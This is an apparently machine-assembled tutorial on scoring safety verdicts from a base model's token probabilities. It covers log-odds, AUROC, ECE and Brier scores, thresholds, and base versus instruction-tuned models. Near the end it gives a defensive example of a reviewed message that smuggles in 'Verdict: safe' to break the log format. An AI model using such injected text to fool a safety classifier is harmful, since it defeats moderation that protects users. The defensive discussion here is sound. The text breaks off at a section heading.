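# Scoring safety verdicts from a base model's token probabilities and calibrating the scores

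## What a verdict score is and how to judge one

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, without later instruction or preference training. It can still serve as a safety classifier, a program that decides whether a message, a request or a chatbot's answer is harmful. The user writes a document in which somebody is judging the item and stops just before the judgement. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "safe" and "unsafe", and comparing those two probabilities gives a score. This method doesn't require the model to generate any text or to be trained on safety labels.

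The usual tool for this job is a guard model, which developers have fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe most current guard models as predictors of a single verdict word, so their judgement is in that word's probability, as it is with a base model. Because a base model hasn't been trained on many examples to give the right label a higher probability, as a guard model has, its probabilities for the two labels need more interpretation before anyone acts on them.

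### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most common words are one token each, often with the preceding space attached. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a 12-word German title that breaks into 27 tokens. The text so far is called the context, and the list of probabilities for the token that follows is the next-token distribution. In their example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

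Inside the network, each token in the vocabulary first receives a raw number called a logit. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

Software usually returns the natural logarithms of these probabilities, under the name "logprobs".

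Now take a short document of the kind described above:

> Moderation log, 14 March
> Message: What time does the pharmacy close?
> Verdict: safe
> Message: How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key?
> Verdict:

Suppose that "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each, and that the model gives P(unsafe) = 0.12 and P(safe) = 0.28 at the end of this text. The total probability of these two verdict tokens, 0.40, is the verdict mass. The other 0.60 is on continuations such as "needs review" or "fine". Dividing by the verdict mass gives "unsafe" a rescaled probability of 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, rescaled the probabilities of their label words in the same way when they used GPT-3 to classify film reviews, questions and news topics.

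The verdict score carries the same information on another scale:

verdict score = ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe) = ln 0.12 − ln 0.28 ≈ −0.85.

The verdict score s is the log-odds of p, the rescaled probability of an unsafe verdict, so a higher score means the item is more likely unsafe. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. If p is 0.30, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43, and the natural logarithm of the odds is −0.85. The formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts a score back to a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, a score of 2.2 to 0.90 and a score of 4.6 to 0.99. Log-odds are convenient because they have no upper or lower limit, and because a bias that multiplies every item's odds by the same factor adds the same constant to every score.

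The softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction, so the verdict score is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". The verdict mass cancels too, so probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0028 would give the same −0.85, even though 99.6% of the model's probability would lie on something other than a verdict. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this difference of log probabilities to test whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI. Laubrock also recorded the combined probability of the two answers and excluded conditions where it was below 30% from the statistical comparisons.

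### Whose verdict the number predicts

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe base models as predictors of how a document continues, which simulate the people and characters in it in order to predict well. On that reading, a score of 0.30 estimates how often a log that began like this one would continue with "unsafe", out of the times it continued with either verdict word. The score is therefore a prediction of the log keeper's verdict, not the probability that the message is harmful. Adding the name of a primary school at the top of the log would probably raise the score, because a school's moderator is likely to be strict, but the message would be no more dangerous.

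Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy dataset of 10,000 short documents by three types of imaginary author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. A small language model trained on these documents, without author labels, still produced mostly coherent ones. Of its documents, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only the author who believed everything. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the fifth token could identify the author type 98% of the time. The question of which propositions this model believes has no good answer. Andreas holds that the same is true of models trained on the writing of people who disagree, because beliefs belong to the individual authors being modelled and not to the model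 as a whole. Other researchers call this *role-play*, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) denies that a base model has any authentic voice underneath the parts it plays.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues against treating token probabilities as probabilities of events. One reason is that writing is a biased record of the world. Language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Moderation records may well have a similar skew, since people write up alarming cases and not ordinary ones. Another reason is that models can reproduce popular errors. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that matches the population's answers will give "flat" a probability of 10%, which measures how common the belief is rather than how likely it is to be true.

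Their coin example is the most relevant to verdicts. In it, a coin lands heads 60% of the time and an author has to guess the next toss. An author who wants to be right says "heads" every time, so a perfect prediction of the author's next word gives "heads" a probability near 1. Similarly, a moderator who thinks a message is 60% likely to be harmful, and must answer in one word, will write "unsafe". A model that predicts this moderator perfectly will give "unsafe" a probability near 1, so predicting the moderator better would make the number a worse estimate of the probability of harm.

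Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state a probability in its output, as a number or in words. They concede that stated probabilities are often poor too, and that in practice the method relies on extensive further training, which a base model hasn't had. Their objection seems right to the extent that a score of 0.30 can't be taken as a 30% chance of harm without checking. It matters less for a classifier, which needs harmful items to score higher than harmless ones and can use labelled cases to estimate how likely harm is at a given score.

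Some evidence also suggests that a model can hold information internally without using it in its answers. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a related gap in instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. A prompt that cast the model as Darwin or another historical figure changed what it asserted, while the readings of truth probes changed little. Neither study concerns safety, but they suggest that a low verdict score is weak evidence that the model has failed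 to recognize the harm in a text, because the prompt may have led it to write as an author who would not mention that harm.

### Ranking

There are several ways to judge a verdict score, and a score can do well by one and very badly by another. The most basic is to check whether unsafe items score higher than harmless ones.

The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked unsafe item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two unsafe items score 1.2 and −0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.1, −0.9 and −2.0. The 1.2 is higher than all three harmless scores and the −0.3 is higher than two of them, so the unsafe item scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

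The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The verdict score and the rescaled probability therefore have the same AUROC, and adding 3 to every score doesn't change it. This makes the AUROC a good measure when a model is biased towards one answer. In Laubrock's authorship test, the model favoured the same answer for more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt. Accuracy would have shown almost nothing in those conditions, but the AUROC could still show whether the graded scores separated the texts.

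Laubrock reports sensitivity as d′, which can be converted to an AUROC. The base version of Gemma 3 12B reached a respectable AUROC of about 0.88 on textbook summaries. The base version of Qwen3 8B reached only about 0.32 on short chat messages, which means that texts by people tended to score as more AI-like than texts by AI. A bias towards one answer can't explain an AUROC below 0.5, because it shifts all scores together and leaves their ranking unchanged. Changing the cut-off can't correct the ranking either. Reversing the sign of the scores would help on the chat messages but hurt on the textbook summaries, where the same model reached about 0.65. Anyone who scores safety verdicts with a base model therefore has to check the direction of the ranking on the kind of text the classifier will be used on.

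### Statistical calibration

A score is statistically calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 are unsafe. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives an example in which ten items all receive 0.7 and the event occurs for seven of them. These scores are perfectly calibrated, although this can't be seen from any single item.

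Real scores are rarely identical, so people usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A reliability diagram plots the share of items in each bin that turned out unsafe against the bin's average stated probability. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Scores overstate the danger in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and understate it in bins whose points fall above.

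The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share unsafe in bin b − average probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and N the number of items overall. Suppose six items receive 0.30 and three of them are unsafe, while four items receive 0.90 and three of those are unsafe. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18.

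Published figures often use a slightly different ECE, which can hide errors in a safety score. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the common version, which bins items by the probability of the more probable label and compares that confidence with accuracy. An item with a 0.30 probability of "unsafe" then counts as "safe" with confidence 0.70. Suppose ten items score 0.30, of which two are unsafe, and ten score 0.70, of which six are unsafe. Binned by probability of "unsafe", both groups are off by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. Binned by confidence, all twenty items sit at 0.70 and fourteen labels are right, so the ECE is zero. The score was too high in both groups, which made it underconfident in the "safe" labels and overconfident in the "unsafe" ones, and these errors cancelled. Binning by probability of "unsafe" is the safer choice for a filter whose two kinds of mistake have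 different consequences.

ECE also depends on how one draws the bins, and on a small sample it will come out above zero by luck even for a perfectly calibrated score. The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for harmless:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

In the first ECE example, the three unsafe and three harmless items at 0.30 contribute 3 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.74 to the Brier sum, and the four items at 0.90 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84. The Brier score for the ten items is therefore 2.58 / 10 = 0.258, and lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell unsafe items from harmless ones, so Lane's ten items still get 0.21 despite being perfectly calibrated. Many papers also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln of the probability given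 to the true label, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. An unsafe item scored at 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood sum.

Good ranking and good calibration can come apart completely. Here are two imaginary scorers on ten items, four of them unsafe.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the 4 unsafe items | 0.40 | 0.40 |
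| Probability given to the 6 harmless items | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, binned by probability of "unsafe" | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Unsafe items flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Scorer A orders the items perfectly but is badly calibrated. Scorer B gives every item the same score, the overall share of unsafe items, so its ECE is ideal even though its scores can't separate safe items from unsafe ones. A low ECE is therefore not enough to judge a scorer without the AUROC.

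A calibrated probability also has to reflect how common harm is, and base models seem to adjust for this poorly. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Changing 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The average shift in the six base models ranged from 0.18 to 1.40. This evidence comes from another task, but it suggests that telling a base model how rare unsafe items are is unlikely to correct its probabilities.

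### The operating point

A filter has to either flag an item or let it through. It flags items that score above a threshold, and each choice of threshold fixes an operating point. Four quantities describe an operating point. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe, and precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe.

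Take 1,000 messages, 50 of them unsafe, and a threshold at which the filter flags 45 of the unsafe messages and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Prevalence is 5%, the true-positive rate 90% and the false-positive rate 10%. Of the 140 flags, 45 are correct, so precision is about 32%. In general, with prevalence π,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Those two rates look inside one class at a time and do not change merely because unsafe items become rarer, whereas precision falls. Sliding the threshold from high to low and plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate traces the curve whose area is the AUROC. The AUROC thus summarises every threshold at once, including many that nobody would use.

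Zhao and colleagues show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. With one of their prompts for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, GPT-3 was so biased towards "Positive" that the default cut-off of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. The probabilities still ranked the reviews well, so moving the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

Lek and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned guard models also shows, on safety data, that the model that ranks best may not be the best calibrated or score highest at a fixed cut-off. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score on a measure related to AUROC that uses precision, with 94.06 out of 100 against 92.66 for their own LLaDA-Guard. But its ECE was worse (0.138 against 0.088), and at a cut-off of 0.5 so was its F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate (82.75 against 84.91). The comparison also shows why a false-positive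 rate means little without the true-positive rate. On a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, WildGuard wrongly flagged about 23%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and the smaller Granite Guardian 72%. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2%, but its average F1 on the mixed benchmarks was 36, which suggests that it lets most harm through at that cut-off.

### Two senses of "calibrate"

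Researchers use "calibrate" in two senses and do not always say which they mean. One is zeroing an instrument before use, and the other is statistical calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean the first, comparing GPT-3 to a voltmeter or weighing scale that needs zeroing. Their method, contextual calibration, divides the verdict probabilities by those the model gives for a meaningless input such as "N/A", which amounts to subtracting a constant from the verdict score.

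Scorer A shows that one kind of calibration does not guarantee the other. Its probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 correspond to verdict scores of −0.41 and −2.20. Suppose that zeroing adds 1.30 to both scores, which raises the probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5, which used to miss every unsafe item, now classifies all ten items correctly. The AUROC stays at 1.00, but the ECE only falls from 0.30 to 0.29, because items that are always unsafe now receive 0.71 and items that are never unsafe receive 0.29. Finding out that 0.71 should be close to 1 requires labelled cases.

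## Choosing between a base model and an instruction-tuned one

An instruction-tuned model will usually follow a written safety policy and answer in the requested format. The argument for a base model is that it learns only to predict the next token, and its probabilities come close to observed frequencies on several kinds of question. Instruction tuning often includes preference training, which rewards answers that people or automated graders like, whether or not answers given 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Preference training can also teach the model the developer's idea of harm, which could distort verdicts under someone else's policy.

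*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) used pretrained models to judge which of two chatbot responses was less harmful, and took the judgement from the probabilities of the possible answers. Comparing two responses is easier than scoring one in at least one respect, because a model's general lean towards "harmful" applies to both and largely cancels.

### What instruction tuning does to answer probabilities

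Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They ended the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities of the letters A to D, much as one would read those of "safe" and "unsafe" to score a verdict. They ran each tuned model twice to separate the effects of training and format, once with the same plain text as the base model and once with the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

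| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
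| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In every pair, the tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than the base model. Tuning added 0.131 to the calibration error on average, and the chat template added another 0.027, so dropping the template from a tuned model removes only a small part of the added error. The increase varied widely between models. Calibration error roughly doubled for Llama 3.1 70B and rose almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B.

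Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined how tuning changes answer-letter probabilities on four multiple-choice datasets, using models from five providers. Many of the tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question. The researchers warn that the ECE can hide this collapse, because it stays low whenever the near-constant confidence matches the model's average accuracy.

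This kind of collapse harms ranking less than it appears to. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2, so a verdict score can still rank the two items.

Tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) had models sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories. Tuning worsened calibration in five of the eight pairs they tested and improved it in three. Llama 3.1 8B is in both studies, and tuning raised its calibration error on MMLU but lowered it here, from 0.396 to 0.329. Ganesh and colleagues let the models write out the category and added up the log probabilities of the tokens they wrote. They call this measure approximate, and it depends on the length of the label, so the results are weaker evidence about one-word verdicts than the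 MMLU test. Still, the base model's error of 0.396 suggests that a base model can be badly calibrated on an ordinary sorting task.

### Judging an answer that is already written

A safety judge gives a verdict on a finished text, which is closer to a method called P(True) than to picking an answer in an exam. In P(True), the prompt contains a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the token "true". Replacing "true" with "unsafe" makes this very nearly verdict scoring.

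Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options to the model separately, so exactly a quarter of the proposed answers were correct.

| Model | ECE, base | Brier score, base | ECE, tuned with template | Brier score, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.215 |
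| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.318 | 0.317 |

The base model has the lower ECE in all six pairs (range 0.021 to 0.191), but the Brier scores make this much less impressive. A judge who ignored the answers and gave each one a 25% chance of being correct would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has the lowest ECE in the table, has almost the same Brier score, 0.188, so it is almost certainly close to Scorer B in the previous section, whose probabilities are right on average but useless for telling items apart. Only Llama 3.1 70B clearly does well on both measures. In each family the larger base model has the better Brier score, which is a reason to use the largest one available.

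Five of the six tuned models have worse Brier scores than the 25% guess. Overconfidence alone can cause this, so the models may still rank answers well. Gemma 3 4B's error of 0.655 is what we would expect if it called nearly every answer true.

The same study found that tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. With P(True), their confidence was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the researchers put an answer in the assistant's turn than when they put the identical answer in the user's turn. Confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but depending on how the researchers asked, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and from about 135% to 243% in the user's turn. Moving the text to the user's turn narrowed the gap between tuned and base models and sometimes closed it. This problem matters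 to anyone who has a chatbot check its own output for safety, but it shouldn't arise in a moderation log written for a base model, because the item is always someone else's text.

### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

It isn't obvious that a model trained to continue documents should have calibrated answers at all. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain it through the training loss. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.70, and this answer is right only 60% of the time. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the actual text. If we lump all the other answers together, the loss on these questions is

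−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the 0.70 to 0.60 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Whenever confidence and accuracy differ, a similarly easy adjustment would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds these easy adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

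The adjustment is easy only if the model can identify a 70% question. This is harder with long answers because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it may have to change the probability of an opening such as "It's" or "The capital". The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can estimate, before writing anything, how its possible answers would be distributed by meaning.

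Nakkiran and colleagues call the result semantic calibration. To measure it, they sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and five worked examples in each prompt. Base models, including small ones, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, typically overconfident.

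Base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. On school-level word problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. This happens because a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so training has no simple way to correct its initial confidence. To check this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

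A one-word verdict straight after "Verdict:" is the easiest case for the theory, because the whole judgement is in one token. A log with a "Reason:" line before each verdict is much harder, and the probability of "unsafe" also then depends on the particular reason the model wrote. If seven out of ten sampled reasons support "unsafe", the ten probabilities may all be close to 0 or 1, and only their average is about 0.7. Müller and colleagues saw a related difference among models trained to reason. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on one option early in their reasoning and their answer probabilities collapsed, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and their probabilities stayed spread out.

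The theory covers any training that uses this loss, including fine-tuning on example answers but not preference training. One family of models based on Mistral 7B fits the prediction: the base model and a version fine-tuned only on examples were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that fine-tuning on examples was enough to damage calibration on MMLU in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They attributed this to the difference between the fine-tuning examples and the test questions.

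The two findings are compatible if the loss keeps a model calibrated only on text that resembles its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues state this condition, and expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The condition is a serious limit for safety work because training data probably contains many exam questions with answers but few moderation logs, and even fewer that apply the policy someone wants to enforce today.

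### Whether a token probability is a belief

Wagner and Abend argue against reading any of these numbers as the chance of an event, using the example of a guesser who always names the likelier side of a coin. If the writer whom the model imitates hasn't seen the outcome, they say, such a reading requires that the writer has the right estimate and gives each answer in proportion to it. The coin guesser fails the second condition. Wagner and Abend also call it a category error to treat the overconfidence of tuned models as a calibration fault, because a model that aims at the best response should put nearly all its probability on one answer.

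The MMLU results don't refute them. When a document contains an exam question followed by "Answer: C", the writer usually had the answer key and reported what it said. Predicting what the writer put is then the same as predicting the truth, and the only uncertainty is the model's. Wagner and Abend accept token probabilities in just this case, where a writer has seen the outcome and reports it faithfully. A moderator has no answer key, and on a borderline message is in the same position as the coin guesser.

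How much this objection matters depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means that a trained reviewer applying a given policy would flag the message, the score should predict the reviewer's verdict. The objection is then much weaker, though the model may still imitate the wrong reviewer. If "unsafe" means that somebody will actually come to harm, the objection applies fully. Wagner and Abend would not accept even the first definition as an account of correctness, because they distinguish the share of annotators who choose a label from the probability that the label is correct. That distinction is not a problem for a filter that has to reproduce a review team's decisions.

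Their remedy, asking the model to state a probability, works badly with base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried it on the same MMLU answers, and the calibration error of the stated percentages ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. All six base models did worse this way than with P(True), so token probabilities are the better choice for a base model, though they are imperfect too. The evidence on tuned models is mixed. All six tuned models in that study also did worse with stated probabilities than with P(True) when the chat template was used, but Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, found that tuned models' stated probabilities were considerably better calibrated than their answer-letter probabilities, although they ranked cases slightly less well.

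A model can give quite different answer distributions to two wordings of the same question, as Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning*. This is another reason to doubt that a single reading shows the model's judgment, since part of the uncertainty in a verdict score may come from the phrasing. They sampled answers across several paraphrases, which gave a better measure of uncertainty without lowering accuracy. By the same logic, a verdict score averaged over a few versions of the log should be more trustworthy than one from a single version.

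### Whom the base model imitates

The most practical objection to base models is that they follow instructions poorly. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their tests of long answers because the models understood the task too poorly. In the comparison by Ganesh and colleagues, a tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.632 overall, as good as the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and better than the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 0.600. Verdict scoring is easier than either of these tests because the model only has to continue a pattern with one word. But a long policy full of definitions and exceptions can still be a problem, because a base model treats it as more text at the top of the document and may or may not predict the verdict of a moderator who has read it carefully.

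A base model may also predict the verdict of a careless moderator. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay on the theory of such models, points out that a predictive model returns what is likely rather than what is best. For example, a prompt that asks for a lot of paperclips gets a story about somebody who goes to a shop and buys them. If most moderation records on the internet are hasty, a hasty verdict is the correct prediction, and a better predictor will reproduce that haste more faithfully.

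A base model may also continue in the tone of the item under review, which is often abusive. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to give toxic replies to hostile prompts, with estimated probabilities of toxicity that sometimes exceeded 98%. The tuned versions lowered this by more than 30% in some cases. The finding applies only loosely here, because the models were writing free replies rather than verdicts. In a log, the moderator's line follows the abusive message, which should make the model more likely to return to a moderator's voice. But the message could still shift the prediction towards a forum that tolerates abuse, and the score would then be too low for the abusive items it is meant to catch.

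Base models also refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a chat-like format and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Training on large amounts of chatbot output may partly explain why recent base models refuse, but it can't be the only reason, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests.

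These base models refuse 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so they respond differently to the two without any instruction tuning, which is useful for a safety judge. But a refusal can also take the place of a verdict. If the model puts much of its probability on "I" or "Sorry" after "Verdict:", little is left for the verdict tokens, and the score depends on that small remainder. Formatting the document as a record rather than a chat should make this rarer.

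The refusals also raise the possibility that a recent base model has absorbed some of its developer's policy through its training data. Readers of the study pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its training data, and that Qwen2's developers had added instruction data to theirs. Such a model still fits the definition of a base model, since it has only learned to predict text. Anyone who chooses a base model to avoid this influence should check what the developer has disclosed about the training data.

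### From exam questions to safety labels

We found no published calibration tests of base models on safe/unsafe labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) comes close, since its tests include two datasets of toxic comments and harmful prompts, but it uses tuned models. The case for base models as safety judges is therefore indirect and depends on how closely safety labels resemble exam answers.

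A safety label depends on a policy, whereas the right answer to a chemistry question stays the same from one exam to the next. The five main toxicity datasets in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) range from news comments to gaming chats, and each defines toxicity differently. An insult that breaks the rules under a news article may be normal talk in a game, so no fixed score can be calibrated for both. Cruz and colleagues make the same point about populations in general, so their prompts state which population the data describe. A safety prompt likewise has to state the policy.

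Stating the policy in the prompt may not be enough to make a model apply it. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, written guidelines for harms defined by a particular community. Only GPT-4o, its smaller version, Qwen and ShieldGemma 2 detected any of the harms, even though some of the other models had earlier safety training. If tuned models can miss a policy they have been given, there is little reason to expect a base model to apply one from a paragraph at the top of a log.

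Safety labels also differ from exam answers because reviewers disagree. If 60% of reviewers would flag a message, a model predicting a randomly chosen reviewer's label should ideally give "unsafe" a probability of 0.60. A model that gives 0.99 is overconfident, even though "unsafe" is the majority verdict. MMLU can't test this because each question has one correct option, so a perfect model would always be certain.

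Cruz and colleagues tested models on uncertain outcomes. They described people from US census data by features such as age and sex, and asked 17 models questions such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect model should often give middling probabilities. The answer-letter probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Base models overstated the uncertainty, and tuned models understated it. These results are probably a better guide to disputed safety labels than MMLU is, although a census answer is a fact about one person, not a moral judgement or a vote among reviewers. They suggest that a base model's verdict probabilities will be too close to 0.5, and its verdict scores too close to zero.

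Labelled cases can correct that kind of error and a tuned model's overconfidence, because both corrections mostly rescale the scores without changing their order. They can't do much for a model that ranks harmless items above harmful ones. This considerably weakens the argument for base models, whose advantage is in calibration, because calibration is easier to repair afterwards than accuracy. Tuned models were more accurate in all six MMLU pairs and in all six pairs that Ganesh and colleagues could compare cleanly. A team with plenty of labelled cases should probably start with a tuned model. A base model is more attractive when labels are scarce, or when a tuned model would apply the definition of harm it learned in tuning and that definition conflicts with the policy.

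Developers' documents are little help with this choice. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. The dependable way to choose is to run both versions of a model on the same labelled items, under the policy the filter will apply, and compare their AUROC before their calibration.

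## Writing the prompt and reading the verdict tokens

A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt has to be a document in which a verdict is the natural next word. Scoring one item then takes six steps:

1. Write a document around the item, such as a moderation log, a reviewer's form or a list of labelled cases, and stop just before the verdict.
2. Fix the exact character on which the document ends. In the moderation log above, this is the colon of "Verdict:", with no space after it.
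3. Choose the verdict words and look up their tokens in the model's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.
4. Run the document through the model once, without generating any text. This is called a forward pass.
5. Read the log-probabilities of the verdict tokens at the last position.
6. Store the verdict score and the verdict mass.

For the message about the neighbour's shed, step 6 stores the score of −0.85 and the mass of 0.40 from the earlier example. Recomputing stored scores now and then is useful. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which scores YES and NO verdicts, describes doing this for every record, which revealed an out-of-date file that all the version checks had missed.

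### The document

A log shows the model which words its keeper uses for a verdict, but it leaves the policy implicit. A form can state the policy:

> Review form 212
> Policy: Members may not ask for help with theft or break-ins.
> Message: "How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key?"
> Question: Does the message break the policy?
> Answer:

The prompt's layout can matter a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models, most of them base models, on multiple-choice questions. Its prompt for base models opens by announcing multiple choice questions "(with answers)", so it reads like an exam paper with a key. With this prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.9% of MMLU correctly. Adding five solved questions at the top raised this to 65.8%, while listing the options before the question lowered it to 48.0%. A safety form should probably also keep the usual order, with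 the item before the question. Solved cases help, but their order also introduces bias.

The verdict should come before any reasoning, because written reasons can push the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge model wrote its reasoning first and then chose one of four verdicts. Across 279 answers, the verdict it wrote always had a probability of at least 0.99998.

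The item can also break the document's format. A message that contains a line break followed by "Verdict: safe" looks like the end of its own log entry, so the program that builds the prompt should remove line breaks from the item and put quotation marks around it.

### Toxicity judged by "Yes" and "No"

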